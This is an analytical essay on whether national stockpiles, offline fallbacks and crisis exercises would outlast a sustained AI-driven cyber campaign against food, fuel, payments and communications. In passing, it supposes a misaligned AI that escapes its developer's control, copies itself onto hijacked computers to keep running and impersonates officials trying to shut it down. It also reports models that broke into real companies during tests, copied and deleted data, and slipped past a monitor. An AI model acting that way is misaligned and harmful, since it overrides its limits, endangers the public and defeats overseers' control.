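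CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes three moves:

1. The lawmakers spread their defences, and the agent concentrated on West Coast ports, disrupting them for about three to five days. Rail and air transport kept running.
2. The lawmakers protected the main transport hubs. The agent attacked ports again, along with logistics software and the IT services that connect shippers, carriers and terminals.
3. The agent turned to undefended software and corrupted the data used to forecast demand, schedule cargo and choose routes.

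The China-Taiwan war game was about moving troops, but much of the commercial network involved also carries food and medicine. Some attacks caused immediate disruption, while in others the attackers kept access for later use, according to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026). The most useful civilian lesson concerns misdirected deliveries, because a warehouse could keep sending lorries to the wrong places for days before anyone noticed. CSIS recommends backups that nobody can alter and manual procedures for keeping work going.

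The figure of three to five days, however, came from a game in which no port actually had to work without computers or find containers from a printed list. The rules also favoured whoever moved second. If each side has 20 tokens and the defender puts two on every target, the attacker can then put five on each of four targets and win all four. Real defenders face this difficulty too, but the game could not measure how severe it is. CSIS also has an interest in the games' success, because it wants Congress to use more of them in cooperation with think tanks like itself.

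A later simulation dealt more directly with civilians. Its organisers concluded that Washington should prepare for attacks that disrupt civilian services and put pressure on Taiwan without starting an open war (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn*). Plans that depend on a declaration of war would be of little use against such attacks.

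AsiaOne's *Inside Taiwan's nightmare scenario* (2026) describes an exercise for more than 370 Taiwanese government and military officials that combined a Chinese blockade, an earthquake, sabotage, hijacked television broadcasts, a run on the banks and finally an invasion. Combining emergencies makes sense because it forces officials to choose between them. In a discussion-based exercise, though, officials can assign the same lorry to two emergencies unless somebody tracks what has been used.

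### Thirty minutes on a slow network

In August 2026, during its annual air-raid drill, Taiwan's government cut mobile download speeds to 1 per cent of normal for half an hour, first in central Taiwan and three days later in the north. Calls and ordinary text messages still worked. Officials also tested fixed lines, radio and paper procedures. In *Taiwan’s First Mobile Network Slowdown Drill*, Ho and Chen found no earlier case of a country deliberately slowing the public's mobile network for an exercise of this kind.

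In an interview, the researcher Athena Tong argues that some failures appear only when millions of real users are involved. When a page won't load, people refresh it, switch apps and redial, which adds traffic to an already overloaded network. A rule that reserves capacity for emergency calls also has to work across three operators, tens of thousands of masts and many models of phone, and participants in a discussion-based exercise can only assume that it will.

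It is hard to predict from connection speed alone which services will keep working. *Taiwan’s internet blackout drill tests cyberattack readiness* (Yip, 2026) describes a journalist's WhatsApp conversation that ended abruptly. On a connection that normally reaches 100 megabits a second, 1 per cent is 1 megabit a second, which should be ample for a text chat.

People's lack of urgency worried Yip. At Taipei's main station, they watched saved videos or sat on the floor until the drill ended. But waiting is a sensible response to a half-hour inconvenience with a published end time. Their calm is poor evidence of how they would behave on the third day of a real outage, when they needed to buy food or find a relative.

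A live test can reveal only the problems that appear before it ends. In the invented pharmacy from the previous section, three people working on paper can serve 135 of the 300 patients who come each day. If the pharmacy is open for ten hours and the test lasts one hour, about 16 patients have to wait, and staff can catch up that afternoon. After two weeks on paper, 2,310 prescriptions would be waiting. An hour-long test could measure how quickly staff work on paper, but not how tired they would become, when the forms would run out or how many patients would go without medicine.

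Tong also thinks the drill may make Taiwanese people less likely to assume that a war has begun when their phones next fail. This is plausible, but only a real outage can test it. Tong considers a single 30-minute slowdown largely symbolic unless the government goes on to test longer failures, satellite links and the rules for sharing scarce capacity.

There are good reasons not to disconnect everybody for a drill. A South Korean official told Ho and Chen that shutting down a live network would immediately disrupt people's lives and industry, and was "effectively impossible". South Korea uses simulations instead. A longer disconnection could also delay an ambulance or stop an urgent payment.

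Singapore's February 2026 exercise limited real disruption to an hour, during which participating organisations put their non-essential apps into maintenance mode. Businesses also discussed longer failures of power and the internet. In Sweden's Telö 24, about 190 telecoms experts practised repairing equipment and sharing resources in the field, but the damage was simulated. Exercises like these could test real staff and equipment at a much lower risk to the public. A supermarket chain could do something similar by disconnecting one shop's ordering system for a day, with a full delivery ready in case the paper orders failed.

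### Are the weaknesses corrected?

National exercises and large outages keep exposing the same few problems. The best evidence that a problem has been fixed comes from a later outage or a repeat of the same test.

| Problem | Where it appeared | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Phones and data links fail early | Puerto Rico, Iberia, Swiss exercise, GridEx | Japan used emergency roaming between mobile operators in a 2026 wildfire |
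| People don't know whom to contact or who decides | Swedish exercise | More joint exercises, but little public evidence of faster decisions |
| One sector's failure stops another | Puerto Rico, Red Kraken | Finland included water, logistics and energy in its food exercise |
| Customers can't pay | Puerto Rico, Iberia | Denmark's offline cards worked during a short fault in 2026 |

Japan's roaming system, which lets customers use another operator's network in a disaster, is an encouraging example. It started in April 2026, and operators first activated it outside a test on 22 April, when a wildfire disrupted one operator's service in Iwate Prefecture. South Korea required similar roaming after fires at a telecoms building in 2018 and a data centre in 2022. But roaming needs at least one working network, so it would not help if an attack disabled all of them.

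Switzerland acted more slowly. Parliament approved money for the secure data network in 2019, five years after the exercise, and construction was due to continue for most of the following decade. The exercise had also included a pandemic, but the country still ran short of face masks in the spring of 2020. Officials can agree on what is missing and still fail to buy it, especially when they are certain of the cost but don't know whether the emergency will happen.

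Germany's LÜKEX exercise used a cyberattack as its scenario in 2011 and again in 2023. Repeating the subject was sensible, since many officials and nearly all the computers would have changed. But the 12-year gap makes it difficult to tell which problems remained from the first exercise and which were new.

Finland exercises much more often, but it changes sector between exercises. The current one, TIETO26, covers food and water and runs in four phases over 2026 and 2027. Its organisers fear that a large cyberattack could empty shop shelves, according to Technology Industries of Finland's *TIETO26 exercise puts the focus on crisis preparedness in food sector*. Moving from energy to food reaches more companies, but it doesn't show whether the energy companies fixed the problems they found in 2024.

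The supply agency interviewed critical companies and found no improvement in cybersecurity since 2022, despite the large exercises that year and in 2024. This doesn't prove that the exercises failed, because some of the companies may not have taken part, and an exercise about sharing information might improve cooperation without improving any company's own defences.

FedScoop's commentary recommends recording how long each decision took, making someone responsible for each correction and then repeating the test, because the correction may not have solved the problem. National exercises could adopt this at little cost. In TIETO26, for example, a food wholesaler could count how many orders its staff complete on paper in one shift, change the forms or the staffing, and count again before the exercise ends in 2027.

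## How would an AI-driven cyber campaign differ from the emergencies these programmes plan for?

Unlike Hurricane Maria or the Iberian blackout, an AI-driven cyber campaign would have an attacker who could respond to repairs. People might direct the AI systems, or an AI might pursue goals its developers never intended.

### A campaign that people direct

Suppose a hostile government wants to weaken a country without openly going to war. It sets several hundred AI agents, which can work on long tasks with little supervision, to attack grocery wholesalers, fuel depots, payment companies and telecoms firms. Officers choose the targets and the day, and the agents do most of the rest. When a wholesaler restores its ordering system, an agent looks for another way in. Some criminals already work a little like this. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026)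 describes hackers as "AI agent babysitters".

The government in this example has a limited aim and can call off its agents. It also has its own trade and power stations to lose. A criminal gang has less to lose, but it wants money, so it needs victims who can still pay.

### A campaign that nobody ordered

A misaligned AI is one whose goals or behaviour differ from what its developers intended. Suppose such an AI escapes its company's control and runs copies of itself on rented and hijacked computers in a dozen countries. Its goals are to keep running and gain more computing power. It attacks telecoms companies and security firms because they could find it, and these attacks cause food shortages as a side effect.

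This AI would need electricity, data centres and parts of the internet, so it would have a reason to leave some of them working, but no such reason to spare supermarkets.

| | Storm | Conventional war | Ordinary ransomware attack | People directing AI | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | One region | As many as weapons can reach | One company, or a supplier and its customers | Possibly hundreds, in many countries | Possibly hundreds, wherever it finds a use for them |
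| Speed | Often days of warning | Often weeks of build-up | Days or weeks of human work | Minutes or hours for some steps | The same, without waiting for human decisions |
| Adaptation | None | Commanders change their plans | The gang may try again | Agents change methods, people change aims | The AI can change both |
| Attacks on recovery | None | Strikes on depots and repair crews | Often on backup copies | Likely, if the aim is lasting disruption | Likely, if repairs threaten the AI |
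| Someone to deter or negotiate with | Nobody | An enemy government | A gang that wants money | Yes, if investigators can identify them | Perhaps nobody who would keep a bargain |

Deterrence is difficult even when people direct the attacks, because a government cannot credibly threaten retaliation if it doesn't know who is responsible. Raieste and colleagues write that attackers keep each move just deniable enough for the response to stay national and slow.

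If an AI is misaligned, its developer is the easiest party to deter. Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, reports a cyber expert's argument that companies should face criminal charges when their AI hacks. The threat of prosecution could make a company test its models more carefully, but it would not affect an AI that had already escaped.

### Hundreds of victims at once

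The closest thing to a broad campaign so far is "Black October", a wave of cyberattacks that hit hundreds of companies and institutions in October 2026 and continued into November (Ma, 2026, *After the 'Black October' hacking spree*). Security experts also had to rush out fixes for flaws in PHP, a programming language used by nearly 70 per cent of websites. One of the flaws was about a decade old, Lake reports.

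The attacks quickly used up the available expert help. *Cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (The News International, 2026) reports that Sygnia, an Israeli company that helps organisations recover from break-ins, reached its limit on 29 October after simultaneous calls from Asia, the United States and Europe. Companies like Sygnia began turning victims away. Ransomware gangs were overloaded too, which suggests that parts of their work still depend on people.

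Black October shows that attacks can strain many countries in the same month. But nobody has shown that a single group was behind that month's attacks, and they did not stop any country's supply of food, fuel or money. Several groups using similar tools could do a lot of damage without coordinating.

### How capable are the models?

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April. The review combined about fifteen tests and found the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. The tests mostly measured how well a model could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It was less clear that the model was much better than its predecessors at finding new flaws.

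*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports a significant improvement in multi-step attacks. Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, the institute's simulation of an industrial site, in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten, according to Epoch AI. But the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, according to the technology writer Tom Quinn. The institute's simulated networks had no active defenders, and it did not lower a model's score for setting off alarms, according to dgavey's Hacker News discussion, *Evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

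These results are already dated. In September OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, and the company at first limited the model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Even a perfect score would show only that a model can take over test systems, and stopping a country's food supply involves much more.

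### Banks with no time to test repairs

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), an EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system, raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March 2026 to "severe" in June. In a formal warning that July, *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026), the board said AI models can now turn a flaw into a usable attack in minutes or hours, which used to take human experts days or weeks.

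Banks normally test a software repair before installing it, in case it breaks something. If AI finds dozens of serious flaws in a week, a bank may have to choose between leaving them unrepaired and installing repairs it has hardly tested. An untested repair can be as disruptive as an attack. Tronco recalls that in July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike knocked Microsoft systems offline and delayed some people's wages.

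The warning is good evidence that financial authorities take simultaneous failures seriously. It includes no estimate of how likely they are, and it covers only finance, so it is of little use for judging whether mills and fuel depots would keep working.

### Break-ins during tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The company had told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them. In each run, a single copy of a model worked for about 10 to 34 hours.

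Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic reran parts of the test, the model stopped only if the evidence was unmistakable. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. The model copied user data in bulk and deleted records.

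The assessment attributes the incidents to recklessness and biased reasoning. It found no coordination between copies of the AI, no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task. The incidents are therefore strong evidence that an AI can attack real organisations for a day or more without anyone intending it to, but much weaker evidence for an AI pursuing its own ends across a whole country.

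The models ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's public versions, so the same thing is less likely in ordinary use. In a simulated repeat of one test, two newer models took a severely harmful action about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for Mythos 5. Anthropic is judging its own products, but it has given the evaluation group METR wide access for an independent investigation.

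Anthropic and OpenAI have both had this problem. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in July OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner.

### Weaknesses in the mathematics

Cryptography keeps messages secret and lets a computer check who sent them. A bank uses it to check that a payment order is genuine, and a pump controller may use it to check a software update. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

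The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so an ordinary software fix may not be enough, and organisations may have to switch to different methods. The two companies plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027. A water company with hundreds of old controllers in the field could take far longer.

The announcement named no algorithms. It said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the US government's newer standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), three US agencies had also seen no immediate and widespread threat on 2 December, but a notice that the National Security Agency issued alone that day called the discoveries "a significant threat". Without knowing which methods are weak, outsiders cannot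 tell whether an attacker could forge a bank's orders or only read some old messages.

Cryptography based on new mathematics is not guaranteed to be secure either. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme also designed to resist quantum computers. The finding did not affect any systems in use.

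### Why breaking in is not enough

To stop a flour mill for a month, an attacker has to enter the company's network, reach the machines' controls, understand that particular mill, get past its safety devices and cause damage that staff cannot fix by restarting the machines or running them by hand.

Suppose an AI breaks into the networks of 1,000 companies. If one in five gives it a route to the machinery, it succeeds in disrupting a quarter of those, and half of the disruptions last more than a few days, then 25 companies have a lasting physical problem:

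1,000 × 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 25

These fractions are invented, and the real ones could be much higher where many sites use the same equipment. Attackers who raised the temperature of refrigerators in French supermarkets spoiled food in hundreds of shops at once, although the shops could soon restock. An attacker can also stop deliveries without damaging any equipment, as the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline did.

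Attackers face several other limits:

- **Equipment varies.** A method that works on one pump may fail on another maker's, and an attacker can seldom practise on a copy of the whole plant.
- **Computing power costs money.** A commenter in the Hacker News discussion put the cost of taking over one simulated company network at around $10,000. At that price 1,000 networks would cost $10 million, which many governments could afford but an escaped AI would have to earn or steal.
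- **Large attacks attract attention.** The more networks an attacker enters, the more chances defenders have to notice it and warn others.

An escaped AI may be easier to limit than a government, because the largest models need many specialised chips, and data centre owners can look for unexplained use and switch machines off. This would not work against stolen or freely available models on an attacker's own computers. McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, argues in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that long-established security basics still decide the outcome. Sophos sells such protection, but the claim is plausible for attacks that depend on old, unrepaired flaws.

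### AI on the defenders' side

Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws before attackers do. Epoch AI tracked 21 notable organisations and found that they recorded 142 per cent more serious flaws in April 2026 than their 2025 baseline, and 262 per cent more in May. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that AI models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks.

Some of this increase may reflect more spending, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. This is encouraging because it suggests that patient checking can leave attackers with little to find.

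Operators still have to repair a flaw after it is found. Raieste and colleagues cite figures showing that the average time between a flaw's publication and its first use in an attack fell from about two months in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. A website's owner can install an update overnight, but a water company may have to stop a pump or replace a controller whose maker has closed. In *‘What the hell is going on?’*, Geller (2026) also expects businesses to struggle to upgrade ageing systems.

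Companies can give defenders their strongest models first, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done. The ESRB expects malicious actors to obtain comparable models eventually, through leaks, theft, independent development or open access. It thinks attackers will probably benefit more in the short to medium term, while defenders' gains will arrive gradually over the next few years. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Several of these companies sell AI or security services, but their timetable is similar to the ESRB's.

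### Help from elsewhere

Cold War planners and Puerto Rico both counted on help from undamaged areas. A hostile government might attack only one country and avoid provoking that country's allies, who could then send generators, banknotes and engineers. A misaligned AI would have less reason to respect borders, and countries that feared being next might keep their engineers at home. Specialist help could run out in either case, as it did in October.

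Sweden's wartime legal powers might not apply to an attack by an AI with no state behind it, even if the attack did as much damage as a war.

### Messages people can trust

Rationing and priority rules work only if people believe the official who announces them. An attacker could send filling stations a false order to close, or use a minister's cloned voice to cancel a ration. Raieste and colleagues think the real aim of a sustained campaign against a democracy is usually to destroy public trust, and they advise governments to tell the truth first. Public opinion might matter less to a misaligned AI, but the AI could impersonate the officials trying to shut it down.

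The Cold War system of code words in sealed envelopes would work quite well against both. A depot manager could check an order against a paper list that no intruder could reach. The public has no such list, so local officials whom people know might have to repeat important announcements in person.

### Knowing when it is over

The end of a cyber campaign could be harder to recognise than the end of a storm or of a war, which usually ends with an agreement. A government that never admitted to a campaign could stop it without telling anyone, and its victims would not know whether it had ended or only paused. They would have to guess how long the attacker could maintain the disruption or renew it after repairs. If a misaligned AI ran the campaign, nobody could call it off. It would end only when people had found enough of the AI's copies or closed enough of the routes into their systems, and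 they might never be sure that they had.

Some emergency powers are designed for short crises. Finland, for example, limits how long health workers can be ordered to work, so a hospital still working on paper in the fifth week would need another staffing arrangement.

### Reconnecting safely

CI Fortify asks operators to prepare for isolation, but they eventually have to reconnect, perhaps without knowing whether an intruder is still inside. After hackers broke into Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud computing platform, officials did not know who was responsible or how far the intruders had got. Ma reports that, according to Reuters' sources, updates to applications on the platform had been blocked since the breach was discovered. A grocery wholesaler with three IT staff would find it much harder to decide when it was safe to reconnect.

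If people ran the campaign, an arrest or a defector might reveal their hidden access points. If a misaligned AI ran it, defenders might also have to doubt the AI tools they used to check their repairs. Anthropic found that one type of monitor it had tested would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the target as simulated. Engineers who could not trust their AI tools would need older, simpler ones and clean copies of their software, and would have to reconnect a few sites at a time.

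## Would the reserves and fallbacks outlast such a campaign?

Reconnecting a few sites at a time is safer but slower, and everybody else has to rely on reserves and fallbacks until the engineers finish. Some countries have enough grain and fuel for many months, but their ways of delivering and paying for them without computers would last only days or weeks, and deliveries could fall short on the first day.

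### From three days to ten months

| Reserve or fallback | Duration | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Household supplies, Britain and Finland | 3 days | Official advice |
| Household supplies, Sweden | At least a week | Official advice |
| Offline card payments, Sweden | Up to 7 days | Card limits based on normal essential spending |
| Vital services on their own resources, Sweden | At least 2 weeks | Planning requirement |
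| Crude oil reserve, United States | About 2 weeks | Total national use, though pumping it out would take about 100 days |
| Isolated operators, United States | Weeks to months | Planning assumption |
| Isolated operators, Australia | 3 months | Target |
| Society during a European war, Sweden | At least 3 months | Planning assumption |
| Fuel, Finland | At least 5 months | Stock, compared with expected need in a crisis |
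| Grain, Finland | 9 months | Unmilled stock, compared with normal use |
| Antimicrobials, Finland | 10 months | Legal minimum, which companies may get permission to miss |

Only the grain, fuel and crude oil figures describe existing stocks. A target can be far from what a country could manage. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs' *Rebuilding Sweden's crisis preparedness* reports that after the Cold War people said Sweden could cope for just one week if attacked.

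The two-week requirement comes from *The Strategic Environment and Planning Assumptions for Swedish Total Defence, 2025–2030* (2026), which the Swedish Armed Forces wrote with the civil defence agency. The requirement applies to anyone who runs a vital service, public or private. The planners also assume that in a war electronic payments could fail repeatedly across the whole country, for days, weeks or months. Sweden's offline card scheme covers seven days, much less than some of those outages could last.

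### How long did rebuilding take?

A fallback has to last until the normal system returns. Recovery from a cyber incident can take from a few days to several months, according to the *Guidance on effective communications in a cyber incident* from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Three large cases fall in the upper part of that range.

| Organisation | Time to restore | What was working by then |
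|---|---|---|
| State of Nevada, 2025 | 28 days | Statewide services |
| Irish health service, 2021 | 130 days | All servers and about 99 per cent of applications |
| Saudi Aramco, 2012 | About 5 months | The company network |

The Nevada figure comes from *Nevada completes 28-day recovery from statewide cyber incident*, by the governor's press secretary, Meny (2025). The Irish figure comes from *Financial impact of cyber security attack*, by Ireland's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (2022), which compares it with an IBM review of 550 organisations that had suffered data breaches. Those organisations took an average of 70 days to contain the breach and restore service.

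Ireland's health service had about half of its servers and applications back after a month. The attackers had released a decryption key within a week, and according to PwC's independent review, *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), it is highly likely that recovery would have taken considerably longer without it. Attackers who wanted lasting disruption would not hand over a key. But the health service had no list of which systems to restore first, so a better-prepared organisation might have recovered faster.

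All three victims could also call on outside specialists, but the Australian Signals Directorate expects operators to compete for equipment vendors, incident responders, fuel and chemicals in a crisis. If a country's specialists can rebuild ten sites at once and each site takes 28 days, rebuilding 100 sites after an attack would take 280 days, and the average site would wait 154 days. AI tools might speed up rebuilding, but there is little public evidence of how much.

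### A stock under repeated attack

The simple model below illustrates what happens to a stock when attackers strike repeatedly. Its numbers are not forecasts.

Suppose a supply service works for T days between attacks and then takes R days to restore. The share of the time that it works is

A = T ÷ (T + R)

The country starts with a stock S, measured in days of normal use. Officials hold demand to a fraction c of normal throughout, and normal deliveries arrive whenever the service works. As long as c is larger than A, the stock lasts

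days until empty = S ÷ (c − A)

Take a stock of 90 days and a ration of 70 per cent, so S = 90 and c = 0.7.

| Pattern of attacks | Working share A | How long the stock lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Service never returns | 0 | About 129 days |
| 5 days working, 20 days down | 0.2 | 180 days |
| 20 days working, 20 days down | 0.5 | 450 days |

If A is at least 0.7, deliveries keep up with the ration and the stock need not run out. If each repair takes 20 days, that requires about 47 days of operation between the end of a repair and the next attack.

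A depends only on the ratio of T to R, so halving the repair time helps as much as doubling the time between attacks. This favours defenders, who have more control over their repairs than over an attacker's timetable.

The long durations depend on people accepting rations even while the computers work. If everyone returns to normal use as soon as service resumes, each day's deliveries cover only that day's needs and the reserve never refills. The 450 days then fall to 257, and the 180 days to 161. To prevent this, officials would have to keep ration cards in force while lorries were running normally, which would be hard to defend in public.

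The formula also uses averages, so it can mislead when a single outage is long. If repairs took 130 days, as they did in Ireland, the 90-day stock would run out on day 129, just before the service returned, no matter how many quiet months the attacker planned to allow afterwards.

Two other simplifications have opposite effects. In practice, services come back gradually, which helps because a country could restore its most important systems in the first month. But a restored service doesn't work normally straight away. The Comptroller and Auditor General reports that Irish health staff needed considerable effort to enter their backlog of paper records, and that some data was permanently lost.

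Buying more can refill a reserve faster than rationing, if there is anything to buy. Finland decided in December 2022 to add to its emergency grain and had finished by the end of March, according to the National Emergency Supply Agency's *Procurement of additional grain for emergency stockpiles completed* (2023). That raised the stock from six months' supply to nine. A well-organised agency with working computers and banks therefore needed more than three months to buy three months' grain, and could not do so in a 20-day gap between attacks.

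### When only 40 per cent gets through

All these durations assume that the goods can leave the warehouse. Suppose that staff working without computers can distribute only 40 per cent of the normal volume. The ration is 70 per cent of normal use, so from the first day people would receive 40 per cent instead of 70. Holding more stock, even 900 days' worth, would not reduce this shortfall.

The 90 days' stock would last 225 days but, as with the slow flour mills, only because people were getting less of it.

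The 40 per cent figure is invented. The real figure would differ between foods such as flour and fresh milk, and no government seems to have published a measurement for its food supply. This is probably the most important missing number in the subject, because it determines whether large stocks would help in the first weeks.

Supplies already at home don't need distributing, and they last longer when some deliveries still arrive. If a household is short by 0.3 of a day's supplies each day, three days' supplies would fill the gap for ten days, and a week's supplies for about 23. In the pattern of 20 days working and 20 days down, a household with a week's supplies would use six days' worth in each outage. It could buy replacements before the next outage, because lorries could carry more than the ration while systems were working. The national stock would still last 450 days.

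A family with a week's food might get through more than a year of this pattern, while a family with three days' food would run short on the eleventh day of every outage. Families with no food at home would run short on the first morning, and local officials would have to send them a larger share of the food that arrived.

Rationing works much less well for medicine. Most patients can't safely take only 70 per cent of their insulin, so c is 1 and any shortfall in dispensing does harm. The invented pharmacy that could serve only 135 of its 300 daily patients when working on paper would still turn away 165 if the importer had ten months' stock. While systems work, doctors could reduce the problem by prescribing two months' tablets at once, as long as the medicine keeps and is safe to store at home. This would move part of the reserve from a warehouse to patients at little cost.

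### Which link fails first?

In a long computer failure in Sweden, distribution would probably fall short first, on day one. People who carry only a phone might also be unable to pay that day. On day eight, a household that had spent at the expected rate would reach its offline card limit, and a household with a week's food and no deliveries would have run out. Companies that had prepared for exactly two weeks would run into trouble on day 15. A national grain reserve the size of Finland's would still be almost full.

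Repeated attacks affect these links differently. For payments, the length of the longest outage matters more than the average. A card's offline count resets after one approved online purchase, so cards could keep working through any number of five-day outages with short gaps between them, but they would fail in every 20-day outage. If the gaps were as long as the outages, A would be 0.5 and the food stock would last 450 days in both campaigns.

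A power cut would again change which reserves run out first. The Swedish Armed Forces assume that liquid fuel, including fuel for backup power, could become very scarce even in peacetime. If it couldn't get more diesel, an isolated waterworks with a three-day supply would stop on the fourth day, even if its control system was prepared to run for three months without the internet.

Jarna Hartikainen, who heads preparedness planning at Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency, says the main lesson of its programmes is "how everything affects everything else". Every sector needs energy, transport, digital services, food and water from the others. Buying a tenth month of grain would therefore probably do less good than spending the same money on printed delivery lists, practice for warehouse staff and a second week of offline payments.

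### Time to isolate, rebuild and check

A reserve lasts for days, and in that time engineers have to disconnect vital systems, rebuild the damaged ones and make sure the intruder has gone.

On 28 July 2026 the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies published joint advice on disconnecting vital systems (CISA (2026)). The Australian Signals Directorate's *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems* lists advanced AI as one factor making attackers more dangerous.

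The advice describes how an imaginary electricity transmission company could disconnect in five steps:

1. Stop remote workers from reaching the control systems.
2. Stop office staff from reaching them over the company network.
3. Cut all links between the control systems and other company systems.
4. Cut the less important links to other companies' control systems.
5. Isolate the vital systems completely.

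The company should decide in advance what would trigger each step. It can then take the first two when a threat appears, with little effect on customers, and save the last for a real emergency.

Disconnection can stop a service. Control systems often depend on the office network for their clocks, logins and backup copies. Unless the operator has replaced these, staff who disconnect the two may be unable to log in. Some software licences also depend on a connection to a server. TechInformed reports that CISA has asked suppliers to look for licences and contracts that could hinder disconnection. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping a printed copy of the isolation plan and testing the isolation of all vital systems, because a test of only some may miss a dependency.

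An isolated system also becomes less safe as the weeks pass, because it misses security updates. Staff have to carry data in on memory sticks, and the machine that checks the sticks for harmful software may be out of date too. After three months, the system could return to the internet with flaws that others have already fixed. Companies with widely scattered sites, or whose work depends on the internet, may be unable to disconnect fully.

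Isolation may also come too late. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that malware already inside a system may activate after the links are cut, and that ordinary backups may no longer be trustworthy. It therefore asks operators to be able to rebuild vital systems completely, using tested offline copies and spare equipment stored where staff can reach it quickly.

The Irish hospitals where investigators found signs of the attackers show how specialists can check systems while people work. They searched each hospital for traces of the intruders before reconnecting it. Hospitals first regained their internal systems without internet access, then a few specific internet uses, and finally normal access. The process ran from mid-May to 10 September, but many hospitals could use their own systems well before it ended.

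Extra days of reserves or fallbacks are most useful when they cover the last days of rebuilding. If a wholesaler needs 28 days to rebuild and its fallbacks last 21, seven more days would prevent a week without deliveries. A further seven days would help only if rebuilding took longer than expected or another attack followed. Sweden's two-week requirement is half as long as Nevada's recovery, and the three-month targets are about 40 days shorter than Ireland's.

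### Do fallbacks only delay collapse?

Even so, if nothing improves before a 180-day stock runs out, the country will only have postponed its famine.

Sweden's three-month figure originally rested on the hope that help would arrive from abroad. The Swedish Defence Commission (2017) expected other countries to take a relatively long time to agree on support, and even longer to make a practical difference. Until then, Sweden would have to "endure the hardships unaided". This argument is good when an enemy attacks one country, but much weaker if a campaign hits the countries Sweden expects help from in the same month.

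The 2026 planning assumptions give another reason for two weeks of self-reliance, one that applies even if no outside help comes. It would give society more room to reorganise production, transport and the flow of goods for a war that could last for years.

Reorganisation could also change the result in the model. Suppose manual distribution starts at 40 per cent of normal, and staff raise it by one percentage point a day as they learn the work, find more drivers and correct the forms. It reaches the 70 per cent ration after 30 days. Over that month, each person's supplies fall short of the ration by about four and a half days' normal supplies, which a week's food at home would cover but three days' food would not. After that, supply depends on the stock and on how much farms, mills and factories can produce without their usual computers.

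Nobody knows whether a country could improve that quickly, because exercises rarely last long enough to measure it. Exhausted staff might even get slower. But the objection depends on a fallback working no better on day 30 than on day one, which seems unlikely for tasks people get better at with practice, such as picking orders from a printed list.

Extra time is also valuable because no one knows how long the campaign will last. A country that can hold out for 180 days outlasts any shorter campaign, including one that ends because the attacker gives up, runs out of money or loses its computers.

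### An attacker who waits

A more worrying objection is that attackers could adapt to the reserves. They could hide until the backups are useless, or let a country recover and strike again when it reconnects.

Ordinary criminals already wait weeks or months inside a network before attacking. PwC found that the intruders in the Irish health service were inside for eight weeks before they attacked. In Nevada, intruders got in as early as May 2025 and the state discovered the attack in August, according to the Associated Press' *Nevada ransomware attack started months before it was discovered, per report*. After a wait that long, an operator that kept only the last month's backups might have no clean copy. Offline copies from before the break-in would still be good for restoring software and settings, which change slowly, but much less useful for stock lists and bank balances.

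Waiting also has drawbacks for the attacker. The Irish health service and its hospitals detected suspicious activity several times before the attack, and a proper investigation might have stopped it. A country also receives normal deliveries between outages, which help it rebuild its stock. In the model, an attacker who allows 47 days between 20-day outages never empties the stock.

The model assumes regular attacks, but a clever attacker could wait for winter, or for a year when a government has already sold much of its reserve, as the United States had by November 2026. Governments that draw down their reserves to lower prices also lose some of their protection against such an attack.

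The best answer to attacks on reconnection is to check the network thoroughly before reconnecting it. A reserve gives engineers time to do this, but where shops are already empty, ministers will press them to skip the checks. Suppose a network takes 20 days to repair and, if engineers reconnect it at once, the intruder brings it down again after five days. Suppose also that ten more days of checking would keep it up for 30 days. Each outage would then grow from 20 days to 30, but A would rise from 0.2 to 0.5 and the 90-day stock would last 450 days instead of 180.

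This answer depends on the checks finding the intruder, which is the point with the least evidence. Ireland, Nevada and Saudi Aramco each recovered from one attack, so their recoveries don't show how long a rebuilt network would survive if somebody tried to break in again every week.

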